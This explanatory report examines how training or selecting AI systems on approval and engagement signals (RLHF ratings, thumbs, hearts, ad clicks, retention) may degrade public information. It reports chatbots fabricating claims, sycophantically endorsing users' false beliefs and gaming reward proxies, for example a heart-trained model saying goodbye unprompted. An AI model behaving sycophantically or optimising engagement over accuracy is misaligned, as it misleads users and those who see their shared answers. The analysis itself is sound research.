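# AI systems that remix information and generate content for engagement: effects on the information ecosystem

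## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Grok, the assistant on the social network X. Much of their output summarises, rewrites or recombines material that people had already published. This report calls that information remixing, which is not an established technical term. Developers often adjust these systems based on how people react to the answers, and social media platforms often rank posts by the reactions they expect. Whether this makes public information worse is an open question, and it depends on several separate claims that people tend to treat as one.

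Suppose a woman in Christchurch already believes that a government institute is making it rain. She asks a chatbot, "The weather institute is seeding our clouds, isn't it?" The answer is yes, with dates and reasons. She gives it a thumbs-up and posts a screenshot on Facebook as proof. The company's logs now record that this answer pleased a customer, and her friends have something that looks like evidence.

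The woman is invented, but Facebook users have posted such screenshots. Atkinson's *Inaccurate AI chatbot outputs fuel NZ cloud-seeding conspiracy claims*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, describes people sharing answers from Meta's chatbot as proof that New Zealand's National Institute of Water and Atmospheric Research seeds clouds, which it does not. The question in one screenshot was neutral, though, so the error looks like fabrication rather than agreement with the user. When AAP's fact-checkers asked the chatbot the same question, it found no evidence of current operations. An AFP report carried by Energy Daily describes a similar case, in which Grok labelled an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon "genuine" and many users then cited the label as evidence.

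Cases like these are easy to collect, but they don't show what chatbots usually do. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of chatbots' replies to questions about conspiracy theories, found that the systems tended to counter the theories with facts. Grok stood out, especially Grok-2 Mini in its "Fun Mode", whose reply about the 9/11 attacks included the line "where there's smoke, there could be fire." Those models are now old, so the audit is more useful as a caution about anecdotes than as a description of current systems.

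### Four measures of information quality

The information ecosystem is the people, institutions and systems that produce, distribute, check and use public information, together with the incentives that link them. It includes the woman in Christchurch, the chatbot, Facebook's ranking software, the fact-checker and the advertiser whose money pays for the page.

To say that an information ecosystem is getting worse, one needs some idea of what good information is. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers by AI research agents, follows an older tradition that defines data quality as fitness for use and treats accuracy as one of several dimensions. Four of these dimensions matter for the argument here.

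Accuracy is whether claims are true, and traceability is whether a reader can follow a claim back to a source that supports it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures a similar property, groundedness, as the share of a response's claims that trace to an identifiable source. Finding the right number somewhere in the source material is not enough to establish traceability, because the number may belong to a different claim. *Beyond fabrication* calls the presence of a value a poor proxy for where it came from.

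Diversity is how much of the range of relevant answers a reader can find. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), which models search engines and chatbots mathematically, scores diversity by comparing how often each relevant answer appears with how often it should appear given its quality. The last measure is calibration, or whether a system's confidence matches the evidence. If a system gives 0.8 as its confidence, it should be right about eight times in ten. You can only check this over a large number of answers.

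These measures can move in different directions. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, in *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники* ("AI chatbots make mistakes and invent sources"), relayed a Fox News account of a study that put 100 political questions to four paid chatbots and asked for sources each time. On claims designed to expose left-wing misconceptions, Claude judged 81% correctly and ChatGPT 75%, but 57% of ChatGPT's links worked and supported the answer, against 44% of Claude's. A reader who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would have gained accuracy on those claims but lost traceability. The figures are third-hand, so their exact sizes deserve little weight, but the pattern is plausible. Diversity can also fall while accuracy rises, as when one correct paragraph that everybody reads replaces ten forum threads, three of them wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues for this reason that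 regulators should look at the provenance and diversity of sources as well as at errors.

### How people's reactions get into a model

A chatbot begins as a base model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it gradually gets better at predicting what comes next. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

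A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, so the difference a user notices is mostly in style.

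Those later stages are called post-training. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then they collect preference comparisons, in which a labeller, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Labellers can't read every answer the model will produce, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a single number predicting how well it will be received. In the last step, the chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from how it behaved before this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

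A labeller's choice and the thumbs-up in Christchurch are both approval signals, because in each case somebody has judged the answer to be good. Clicks, shares, time spent and return visits are engagement signals, where the company infers interest from behaviour without anyone making a judgement. A person can spend ten minutes on a page because it is excellent or because it is infuriating.

Some training uses neither kind of signal. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a test that runs the program, regardless of whether people like the answer.

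Recommender systems rank finished posts, videos or articles for each user, commonly by predicted engagement rather than by date, as older feeds did. The ranking doesn't change the post or the model that made it. Engagement-optimised generation uses people's reactions to shape the content itself, either by training a model on engagement signals or by keeping and repeating the outputs that earn the most engagement. For example, a page owner might post twenty AI-generated pictures, see which one gets the most engagement, and ask the image generator for forty more like it. Reactions have then shaped the new pictures, although no one has retrained the model.

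### Why a proxy can drift from its target

Developers want good answers, but they can't measure "good" directly at scale, so they optimise a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective". School exams are a decent proxy for learning until teachers start teaching only the exam.

In a hypothetical example, a user's question contains a mistake, and a model drafts 100 answers. Eighty correct the mistake and twenty go along with it. A reward model scores the drafts, and because it was trained on the preferences of labellers who liked agreement, five of the ten top-scoring drafts go along with the mistake. A draft picked at random would repeat the mistake one time in five, while a draft picked from the top ten would repeat it one time in two. Picking from the top ten therefore raises the average score but lowers accuracy.

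The result in the example depends on who is over-represented among the top scorers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If an unwanted trait is more common among high-scoring answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common in the output. The bias has to be in the reward already, because optimisation doesn't create it.

A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert recounts, also measured drift directly. They split a set of preference data in half, using one half to build the reward model that trained the chatbot and the other to build a second reward model that scored the chatbot but played no part in its training. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Because both models were built from the same collection of human choices, the test could detect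 the chatbot exploiting quirks of one model but not a bias that the labellers shared. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, though developers can limit it, for example with the penalty on drift.

### Four things that are not the same

Sycophancy is affirming a user's stated or implied view, or flattering the user, when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the update was sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, points out that a model can be courteous without endorsing a false premise. In a pure case of sycophancy, a bookkeeper tells a chatbot trained only on labellers' comparisons that 17 times 24 is 418 and asks it to carry on, and the chatbot accepts the wrong figure. The conversation is private, the output is one short reply, and nobody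 means to deceive anyone.

Platforms can optimise for engagement without AI-generated content. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) mentions a verdict from March 2026, in which jurors in California decided that Meta and YouTube had negligently built their platforms to "addict" young people. A feed can do that with videos that were filmed by real people and contain nothing false.

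AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content that people produce in volume, usually for attention or revenue, though the term has no agreed definition. It can exist without a feed, as with "workslop", the padded AI-generated memos and reports that employees send one another, wasting their readers' time. No ranking algorithm spreads workslop, so Weedon and colleagues leave it mostly outside their scope. Other participants in the workshop behind their report wanted to use "slop" more broadly.

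Disinformation depends on intent, and people were spreading it long before chatbots existed. AAP FactCheck's *Manipulated TV footage used to spread false 'chemtrails' claim* describes an altered clip of the Australian presenter Angela Bishop. She called "chemtrails" a conspiracy theory in the original broadcast, but someone edited the clip so that she appeared to say aircraft were slowly poisoning people. Such an edit doesn't require a language model, a flattered user or a large volume of easily produced content.

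Real cases often mix these categories. "Shrimp Jesus", a series of surreal AI images that spread on Facebook in 2024, was slop, and the spam networks behind many of the posts were optimising for engagement. The woman in Christchurch encounters a sycophantic chatbot and then perhaps a feed that rewards her screenshot, but she isn't spreading disinformation in this sense because she believes what she shares. The distinction matters for remedies because retraining a chatbot would do nothing about the Bishop clip.

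### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that AI systems make public information worse looks like this:

1. People's reactions select AI systems or their outputs.
2. Those reactions track information quality imperfectly.
3. Stronger selection enlarges the gap between what wins and what is good.
4. The output reaches many people or displaces better material.
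5. Readers, platforms and markets do not correct the damage.

If all five hold, selection by reaction lowers the quality of the information ecosystem on at least one of the four measures. If the third were false, there could still be harm, but it would not grow as companies optimise harder. If the fourth were false, the harm would stay mostly inside private conversations.

Training records would be the best evidence against the first premise. They could show that a company collects thumbs-ups but never trains on them, or that its models learn mostly from automatic checks. The second possibility is already plausible for code and mathematics, where Lambert describes rapid growth in training with such checks. It is less plausible for advice, politics or news, where no program can test whether an answer works. For feeds, the premise would be false if ranking and pay did not depend on reactions.

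Hardly anyone would deny the second premise as worded, since nobody's judgement is perfect. The dispute is over whether labellers' errors are biased in one direction. Random errors roughly cancel out over enough comparisons, but errors that favour what labellers already believe do not. There is some evidence of such a bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in preference data from the AI company Anthropic that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. A finding that people choose the accurate answer just as reliably when it tells them they are wrong would be evidence against this bias.

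Premise three is the most conditional. Shapira and colleagues identify circumstances in which optimisation does not amplify sycophancy, such as when the reward favours corrections both on average and among the very highest scores, or when the base model's confidence in the facts is so high that the user's opinion hardly changes its output. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise interprets their result as showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the comparison data. Evidence against premise three would be a series of models whose accuracy keeps pace with their scores as optimisation increases, including on questions that contain a false premise.

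For the fourth premise, it helps to distinguish prevalence, the share of existing items that are AI-generated, from exposure, the share of what people actually see that is AI-generated. A million AI-generated pages that nobody opens raise prevalence but barely change exposure. Grok illustrates why both matter. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, between February and September 2025. But *Asking Grok* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the calls on Grok are in replies within existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see them. Low exposure would count against the premise, and so would evidence that the AI answer replaced something worse, such as a rumour.

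The last premise would fail if errors were caught quickly and the correction reached the people who saw the error, or if users left inaccurate systems for better ones. Chatbots may help correct errors. In the same research by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* cites a lower figure from that research, 54.5%, and also notes that Grok's replies arrive before crowd-written corrections do, though that speed is harmful when a reply is wrong.

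The answer a person gets can then depend on which system they ask. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence. A user who compared Grok's answer with another chatbot's would have noticed the conflict. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact points out that no independent, public-interest body systematically evaluates whether these services are accurate. Customers therefore have little basis for comparing them, which makes it hard for the market to penalize the inaccurate ones.

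## What the systems are trained to win: ratings, clicks and time

The first premise of the argument is that people's reactions select AI systems or their outputs. This is documented for some systems, because their developers have published which reactions they used as a reward and what happened when they gave them more weight. For others, outsiders can see only a thumbs-up button. A paid labeller's rating, a Facebook user's tap on an advert and a person's nightly return to a companion app each give the developer different information, and a model that gets better at winning one of these reactions can get worse at winning another.

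### Labellers, users and voters

RLHF is based on labellers' comparisons of responses, and Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on them. These comparisons don't capture what happens after the labeller chooses. A labeller who compares two explanations of why a boiler keeps cutting out doesn't have the boiler, and so will never find out which explanation was right. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, raises a different objection, which is that labellers follow rules written by researchers, and ordinary users may want something else.

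A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, but few people press it, and those who do may not resemble the rest. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates a single answer, whereas a labeller compares two answers to the same question, so the developer can't tell directly whether another answer would have done better. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's preferences than one trained on full pairs. Thumbs are therefore quite usable for training, and OpenAI has said that the withdrawn GPT-4o update included a reward based on them.

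Meta's team chose a third kind of approval, the heart that users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can leave by pressing and holding an answer. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues compared how closely hearts and thumbs correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. Users whose share of first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and cheerful people may both leave more hearts and come back more. The team still gave the link with retention as one reason for choosing hearts, so it was using an approval signal partly as a proxy for engagement.

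The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart, then combined that prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

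The middle weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the highest by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.4% to a little under 13% in both trained versions. The tone became brighter, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

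The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In one conversation, the model answered a run of gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Overall, 2.8% of its answers contained "bye", compared with 0.72% without the heart reward. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes made the reward a poor choice for a company that wanted long conversations.

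Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They recommend using it alongside separate checks, including one on factuality. Used alone, it could therefore score a false answer as highly as a true one if both were equally warm. The trial doesn't establish that live answers became less accurate, and neither does the fall in helpfulness, because that score comes from another reward model, built on labellers' choices.

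Public leaderboards collect comparisons from volunteers. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site turns the votes into a ranking. Unlike labellers, voters choose their own questions, but they often cannot check the answers any better. People who enjoy rating chatbots are also not a random sample of chatbot users. A high ranking brings publicity, so a developer has a reason to favour whichever version wins votes, even if the votes are never used in training. Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released.

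### Clicks: Meta's AdLlama

A click measures whether a piece of text got someone's attention at that moment. If the text advertises boots, the click doesn't measure whether they fit or exist.

The clearest documented case of training on clicks is AdLlama, a model that rewrites Facebook ads for businesses. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built and tested it. The advertiser writes an original text, and the tool suggests variations that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Advertisers can run up to five versions of an ad at once.

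Before this tool existed, advertisers were already testing several human-written texts against one another with the same picture and target audience, so Meta had an archive of comparisons in which only the wording differed. The team took pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. Suppose a shop ran "New boots in stock" and "Last pairs going fast" beside the same photograph, and 3.0% of viewers clicked on the first and 3.4% on the second. The second would be marked as preferred whether or not the shop was really down to its last pairs.

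The team used only texts with at least 2,000 views, which left about seven million pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs to give each text a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted chance that the higher-scoring text gets more clicks. On pairs it had not seen before, the model picked the winner only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But small changes of wording usually have small effects, and even a slight edge can be worth money over millions of views.

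Meta then took Llama 2 Chat 7B, a small language model it had already trained to imitate curated ads, and used reinforcement learning to tune it to score well on the reward model. Besides the usual penalty for drift, the team added one for length, because the texts tended to get too long. Jiang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. It resembles RLHF, except that the feedback on each text comes from thousands of Facebook users who don't know they are giving it. After a certain number of training steps, the scores could keep rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore chose an earlier stopping point, using a second reward model and a small round of human ratings.

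In the trial, which ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, or roughly 3.3 clicks per hundred views instead of 3.1. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Clicks rose and views did not change detectably, as one would expect if the wording was responsible.

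Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. If so, the texts had been selected by both the people who might click and the advertisers.

In the trial, Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, ads and variations, but not whether the ads were true. The limitations they discuss include creativity, how well the model follows an advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy. Advertisers have to approve each text, which is a real check, since a bookseller will usually notice a discount that the shop isn't offering. But the bookseller also profits from the clicks. The AdLlama trial strongly confirms the first premise, at least for advertising, but doesn't test the second.

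Even for advertisers, clicks are a proxy, mostly for sales. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal, but clicks can be unsteady too. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, describe a system developed at Alibaba that writes product titles for an online shop. Their first attempt, trained on 50,000 click-based pairs, produced titles that beat the human-written ones only 42.1% of the time. They attributed this to products with few views, where a handful of chance clicks can decide the winner. They then gave more weight to pairs in which the gap in click-through was large and the same title also won in a parallel test. The later system has been in use since late 2024, and click-through is 1.11% above the level for human-written titles. The gain is modest, but human-written titles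 are a harder comparison than the AI model AdLlama was tested against.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, trains its ad-writing system with a reward based on the predicted chance that a viewer will click and then buy or sign up (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *RELATE*). The reward includes penalties for factual errors and for exaggerated or misleading claims. It also penalizes stock phrases, because training tends to settle on a few winning formulas and users tire of them. In live use, the rate of clicks that led to a sale or sign-up was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's previous system.

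So a company can include accuracy in the reward if it wants to. But Baidu's engineers add the penalties and the predicted sales into one score, and a misleading claim could still raise that score if its predicted sales outweighed the penalty.

### Time spent and coming back

The company measures session length and return visits from its logs. A long session may only mean that the user had to keep asking the same question, such as how to cancel a subscription. Companies usually report return visits as retention, the share of users who are active again after a set number of days.

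*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is a very frank early account of optimising for both. Chai Research ran an app on which millions of people a day talked to chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. The paper treats being engaging as the goal itself for such chatbots. Its language model, GPT-J, is tiny and long out of date, and the published paper still has some figures marked "X%", so it is best treated as history.

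The team built reward models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would press a button asking for a different reply, and how many stars the user would give. Stars were a weak signal, perhaps because 84.3% of ratings were the maximum of four. The chatbot wrote four replies each time, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. Chai didn't use the predictions to retrain the chatbot. In a 30-day test on new users, the results compared with having no reward model were as follows.

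| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people typing made conversations longest but raised retention the least. Retention rose about twice as much when the system chose replies that people didn't reject, though conversations hardly lengthened. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the two methods clearly affected conversation length and retention differently. Conversation length also depends on factors other than the replies themselves, since adding a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter.

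Retention has remained a standard measure for this kind of product. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which compares chat models, calls it the industry standard and names user engagement as its main objective. *SAGE* (2026) targets return visits directly. It describes software that rewrites the standing instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to increase the share of users who come back the next day. In each cycle, the software analysed conversations with the current version and proposed new instructions, which the developers tested on users for about 48 hours. The best version was kept, so users' behaviour influenced how the chatbot talked to them even though nobody retrained the underlying model.

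Seven of eight cycles produced an improvement. Multiplying the gains together gives 29.4% more next-day returns, but the paper warns that this is too high, because each winning version won partly by luck and the calculation counts that luck as improvement. The company's product-wide figures showed a rise of 13.7% over the same period. It is hard to say whether that is good for users, since some people come back to a mental-health chatbot because it is helping, while others feel better and have no reason to come back.

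Users can return to a chatbot more often without spending more time on it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live trial of a chatbot in which next-day returns rose by 2.15 percentage points and returns within a week by 2.60 points, while active minutes per user stayed the same. In simulations, the method also drew more appreciation and agreement from users and less disagreement, which could be because the chatbot had become more helpful or more agreeable.

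### What the large developers say

A company that promises not to optimise for time spent may still value how often people return. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT by whether people leave having done what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. In the same post, it said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that the product is useful. When it announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent and said ads would not influence answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising, partly because ads would give it an incentive to increase how long and how often people use Claude.

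These companies have an interest in sounding responsible, but their policy statements still have some value as evidence because they are specific enough for a leaked document or a court case to contradict. OpenAI's denial covers session length but not return visits or the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company has acknowledged using in training.

A company can also shape what users get without training on a signal, by using the signal to choose between finished models. Han and colleagues compared ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot and found that the average predicted heart score closely tracked the change in real hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. They suggest using the score, together with other checks, to decide which versions to release. A company that did only this could truthfully say it had never trained on hearts, even though its users would be talking to the version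 that was best at attracting them.

Meta's own engineers have published direct evidence about how it trains its systems. But AdLlama writes advertisements and the experiment with hearts was a trial, so neither settles what Meta AI is optimised for today. Neither paper is evidence about Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. Google and X both sell advertising, which gives the developers of Gemini and Grok a motive to train on engagement. The claim that these chatbots are trained to hold attention is an inference from that motive, not from records of their training.

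### Does coming back mean the system is useful?

An obvious defence of training systems for engagement is that people use useful things more. A carpenter uses a good saw every day, and people return to a chatbot that helps them. If engagement simply reflects usefulness, then selecting for it is selecting for what people want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine when this defence works in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They model feeds of posts or videos and assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy. But people often do things they would rather not do, such as finishing a bowl of crisps because it is there.

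They describe each user as two decision-makers. The deliberate one decides whether to visit the platform and knows what else the time could be used for. The impulsive one takes the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough, without asking whether the visit is still worthwhile. Each item has an average value *v* to the deliberate self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the deliberate self still wants more, and a probability *p* that the item tempts the impulsive self to go on regardless. The authors call *p* moreishness. For a user who visits, the averages are:

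- session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second part covers the items that came after, which lengthen the session and waste the user's time.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and nothing is moreish. The user looks at five items on average and gains 5 units. The platform then changes its content and sees sessions double to ten items, which could happen in two ways. If the content has become more satisfying and *q* has risen to 0.9, the user wanted all ten items and gains 10 units. If *q* hasn't changed but the content has become moreish, with *p* at five-sixths, the user wanted only five items, stayed for another five on impulse, and gains nothing.

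If the content became any harder to stop consuming, a visit would leave the user worse off overall, and the user's deliberate self would choose to stop visiting. Session length would therefore rise steadily until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting an app are often among its heaviest users.

Temptation can make time spent a misleading measure, and so can content that takes longer than necessary to deliver what people came for, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If the score is session length, a chatbot that takes four turns to explain a tax form beats one that takes a single turn.

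Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length leaves users nearly as well off as they could be. Anyone who treats engagement as a measure of usefulness has to argue that the particular product meets those conditions.

Return visits are better evidence than minutes because, in this model, the deliberate self decides whether to visit. A return shows that the user expects the visit to be at least worth making. That is a low standard, and the user who gained nothing overall from ten items only just meets it. The model also omits some causes of addiction, such as the way past use changes what a person wants later. If a notification or loneliness brings someone back, the return is much weaker evidence.

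Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds in mind, and their model fits chatbots imperfectly. People don't use a chatbot quite as passively as they scroll a feed, because they have to write something at each turn. When a programmer comes back to a tool the next day, that is decent evidence that it helped, because the programmer can see whether the code runs and could switch to a rival in a minute. Companion apps are more like feeds, and a longer session or another visit is harder to interpret there.

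For information, the weakest point is the openly stated assumption that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them. Someone who asks a chatbot about cloud seeding and gets a confident, false answer may rate the visit highly and come back the next day. If she never finds out, the error doesn't lower her satisfaction or the company's retention figures, and the data don't include the friends who believe her screenshot of the answer.

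Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey their users, for example by asking how long they had meant to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed. Such surveys could detect regret, but not false answers from an AI system that users still believe. To find those, someone has to check the system's answers.

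## Why training on approval makes models agree

When people check chatbots' answers, they repeatedly find sycophancy, a shift towards what the user already seems to believe. Many researchers attribute this error to training on approval. If they are right, sycophancy is evidence for the second premise, that people's reactions are a biased guide to quality, and for the third, that stronger selection makes the bias matter more. Mathematical analysis shows that training on approval can cause sycophancy, but it is harder to determine how much it contributes in real chatbots. Recent work on open models suggests that it contributes less than the usual account claims.

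### Narrow and broad sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as an answer that endorses a false stance conveyed by the user's message, either openly or through the wording of a question. A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells most people that the capital of Australia is Canberra but says Sydney to those who mention Sydney first, whereas one that tells everybody it is Sydney is just wrong.

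Broader definitions of sycophancy also include flattery, emotional validation, reluctance to push back and acceptance of the user's framing. ELEPHANT, a widely used benchmark, scores open-ended advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the premise of the question. This scoring doesn't require a correct answer, so it can cover personal matters such as a quarrel between sisters. Nobody can say exactly how much validation is too much, but ELEPHANT includes scores for replies written by people as a comparison.

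Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father died last week and that he should have made him see a doctor sooner. The chatbot replies that guilt is a common part of grief and shows how much he cared. This emotional validation raises the chatbot's score on the broad measure, though few people would call it a fault. Under the narrow definition, whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the facts. If the illness was untreatable, the son's belief is false, and agreeing with him would be both sycophantic and cruel. If an earlier visit would have saved his father, a chatbot that said nothing could have been done would be telling him a falsehood to please him. The narrow definition misses that case because the chatbot has contradicted his stated view. A good friend would probably say something both true and kind, and wait to discuss the symptoms.

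So neither definition works well for grief. The narrow one is still more useful for judging accuracy, because a researcher can check the answers against facts, and it is the one the mathematics covers.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues work out where RLHF would end if it ran perfectly. For a given prompt, every possible answer has a probability before training and a reward *r*, and its probability afterwards follows this rule:

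- new probability = old probability × exp(*β* × *r*) ÷ *Z*

The number *β* is the strength of optimisation, and it is smaller when RLHF penalises drift more heavily. *Z* is the average of the weight exp(*β* × *r*) over the old model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. "Old" refers to the model just before this step, which has usually already been trained on example answers.

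The main theorem follows directly: the share of answers that agree with the user changes by the covariance between agreement and the weight, divided by *Z*. Agreement therefore rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have larger weights on average than the others, and falls when it is negative.

Suppose the bookkeeper says that 17 times 24 is 418, and that before this step the chatbot accepts the figure in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. The reward is 1.0 for accepting and 0.5 for correcting, and *β* is 2, so the weights are e², or about 7.39, for accepting and e¹, or about 2.72, for correcting. Multiplying the old shares by these weights gives 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90. The chatbot now accepts the wrong figure in 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of its answers, though it is no worse at arithmetic.

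If *β* increases to 4, the share rises to 76%, as the third premise would predict. If the two rewards are swapped and *β* stays at 2, the share falls from 30% to about 14%, so the same training makes the chatbot more accurate. With the original rewards, a model that initially accepted the figure only 1% of the time would end up at 2.7%, because it gives so few agreeing answers for the training to multiply.

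Stronger optimisation can even reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the other, an unusually clear one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher average reward. The share of answers that agree starts at 30% and rises to 37% when *β* is 1, but falls to 13% when *β* is 2, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few excellent corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, so stronger optimisation doesn't always increase agreement, even when the average reward favours it.

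The bias in the reward comes from labellers' comparisons of answers. In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of 0.5 between two scores means that labellers should prefer the higher-scoring answer 62 times in 100, so the labellers in the example would need only a mild preference for agreement. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it, show which type labellers prefer. Counting how often agreement wins these pairs isn't quite enough to measure the bias, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement in the average reward.

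This bias has no political direction. The reward can favour agreement with a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and with one who thinks it will kill everyone by 2030. Collecting prompts from both camps would not remove the bias.

Labellers might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs-up buttons and public leaderboards would be especially prone to the bias, because their users always rate answers to their own prompts.

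### Do people really prefer agreement?

The first substantial evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user named the wrong author of a famous poem, they often repeated the error, although they could identify the real author if asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, the figure for Llama 2. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are now obsolete, and the figures should not be applied to today's products.

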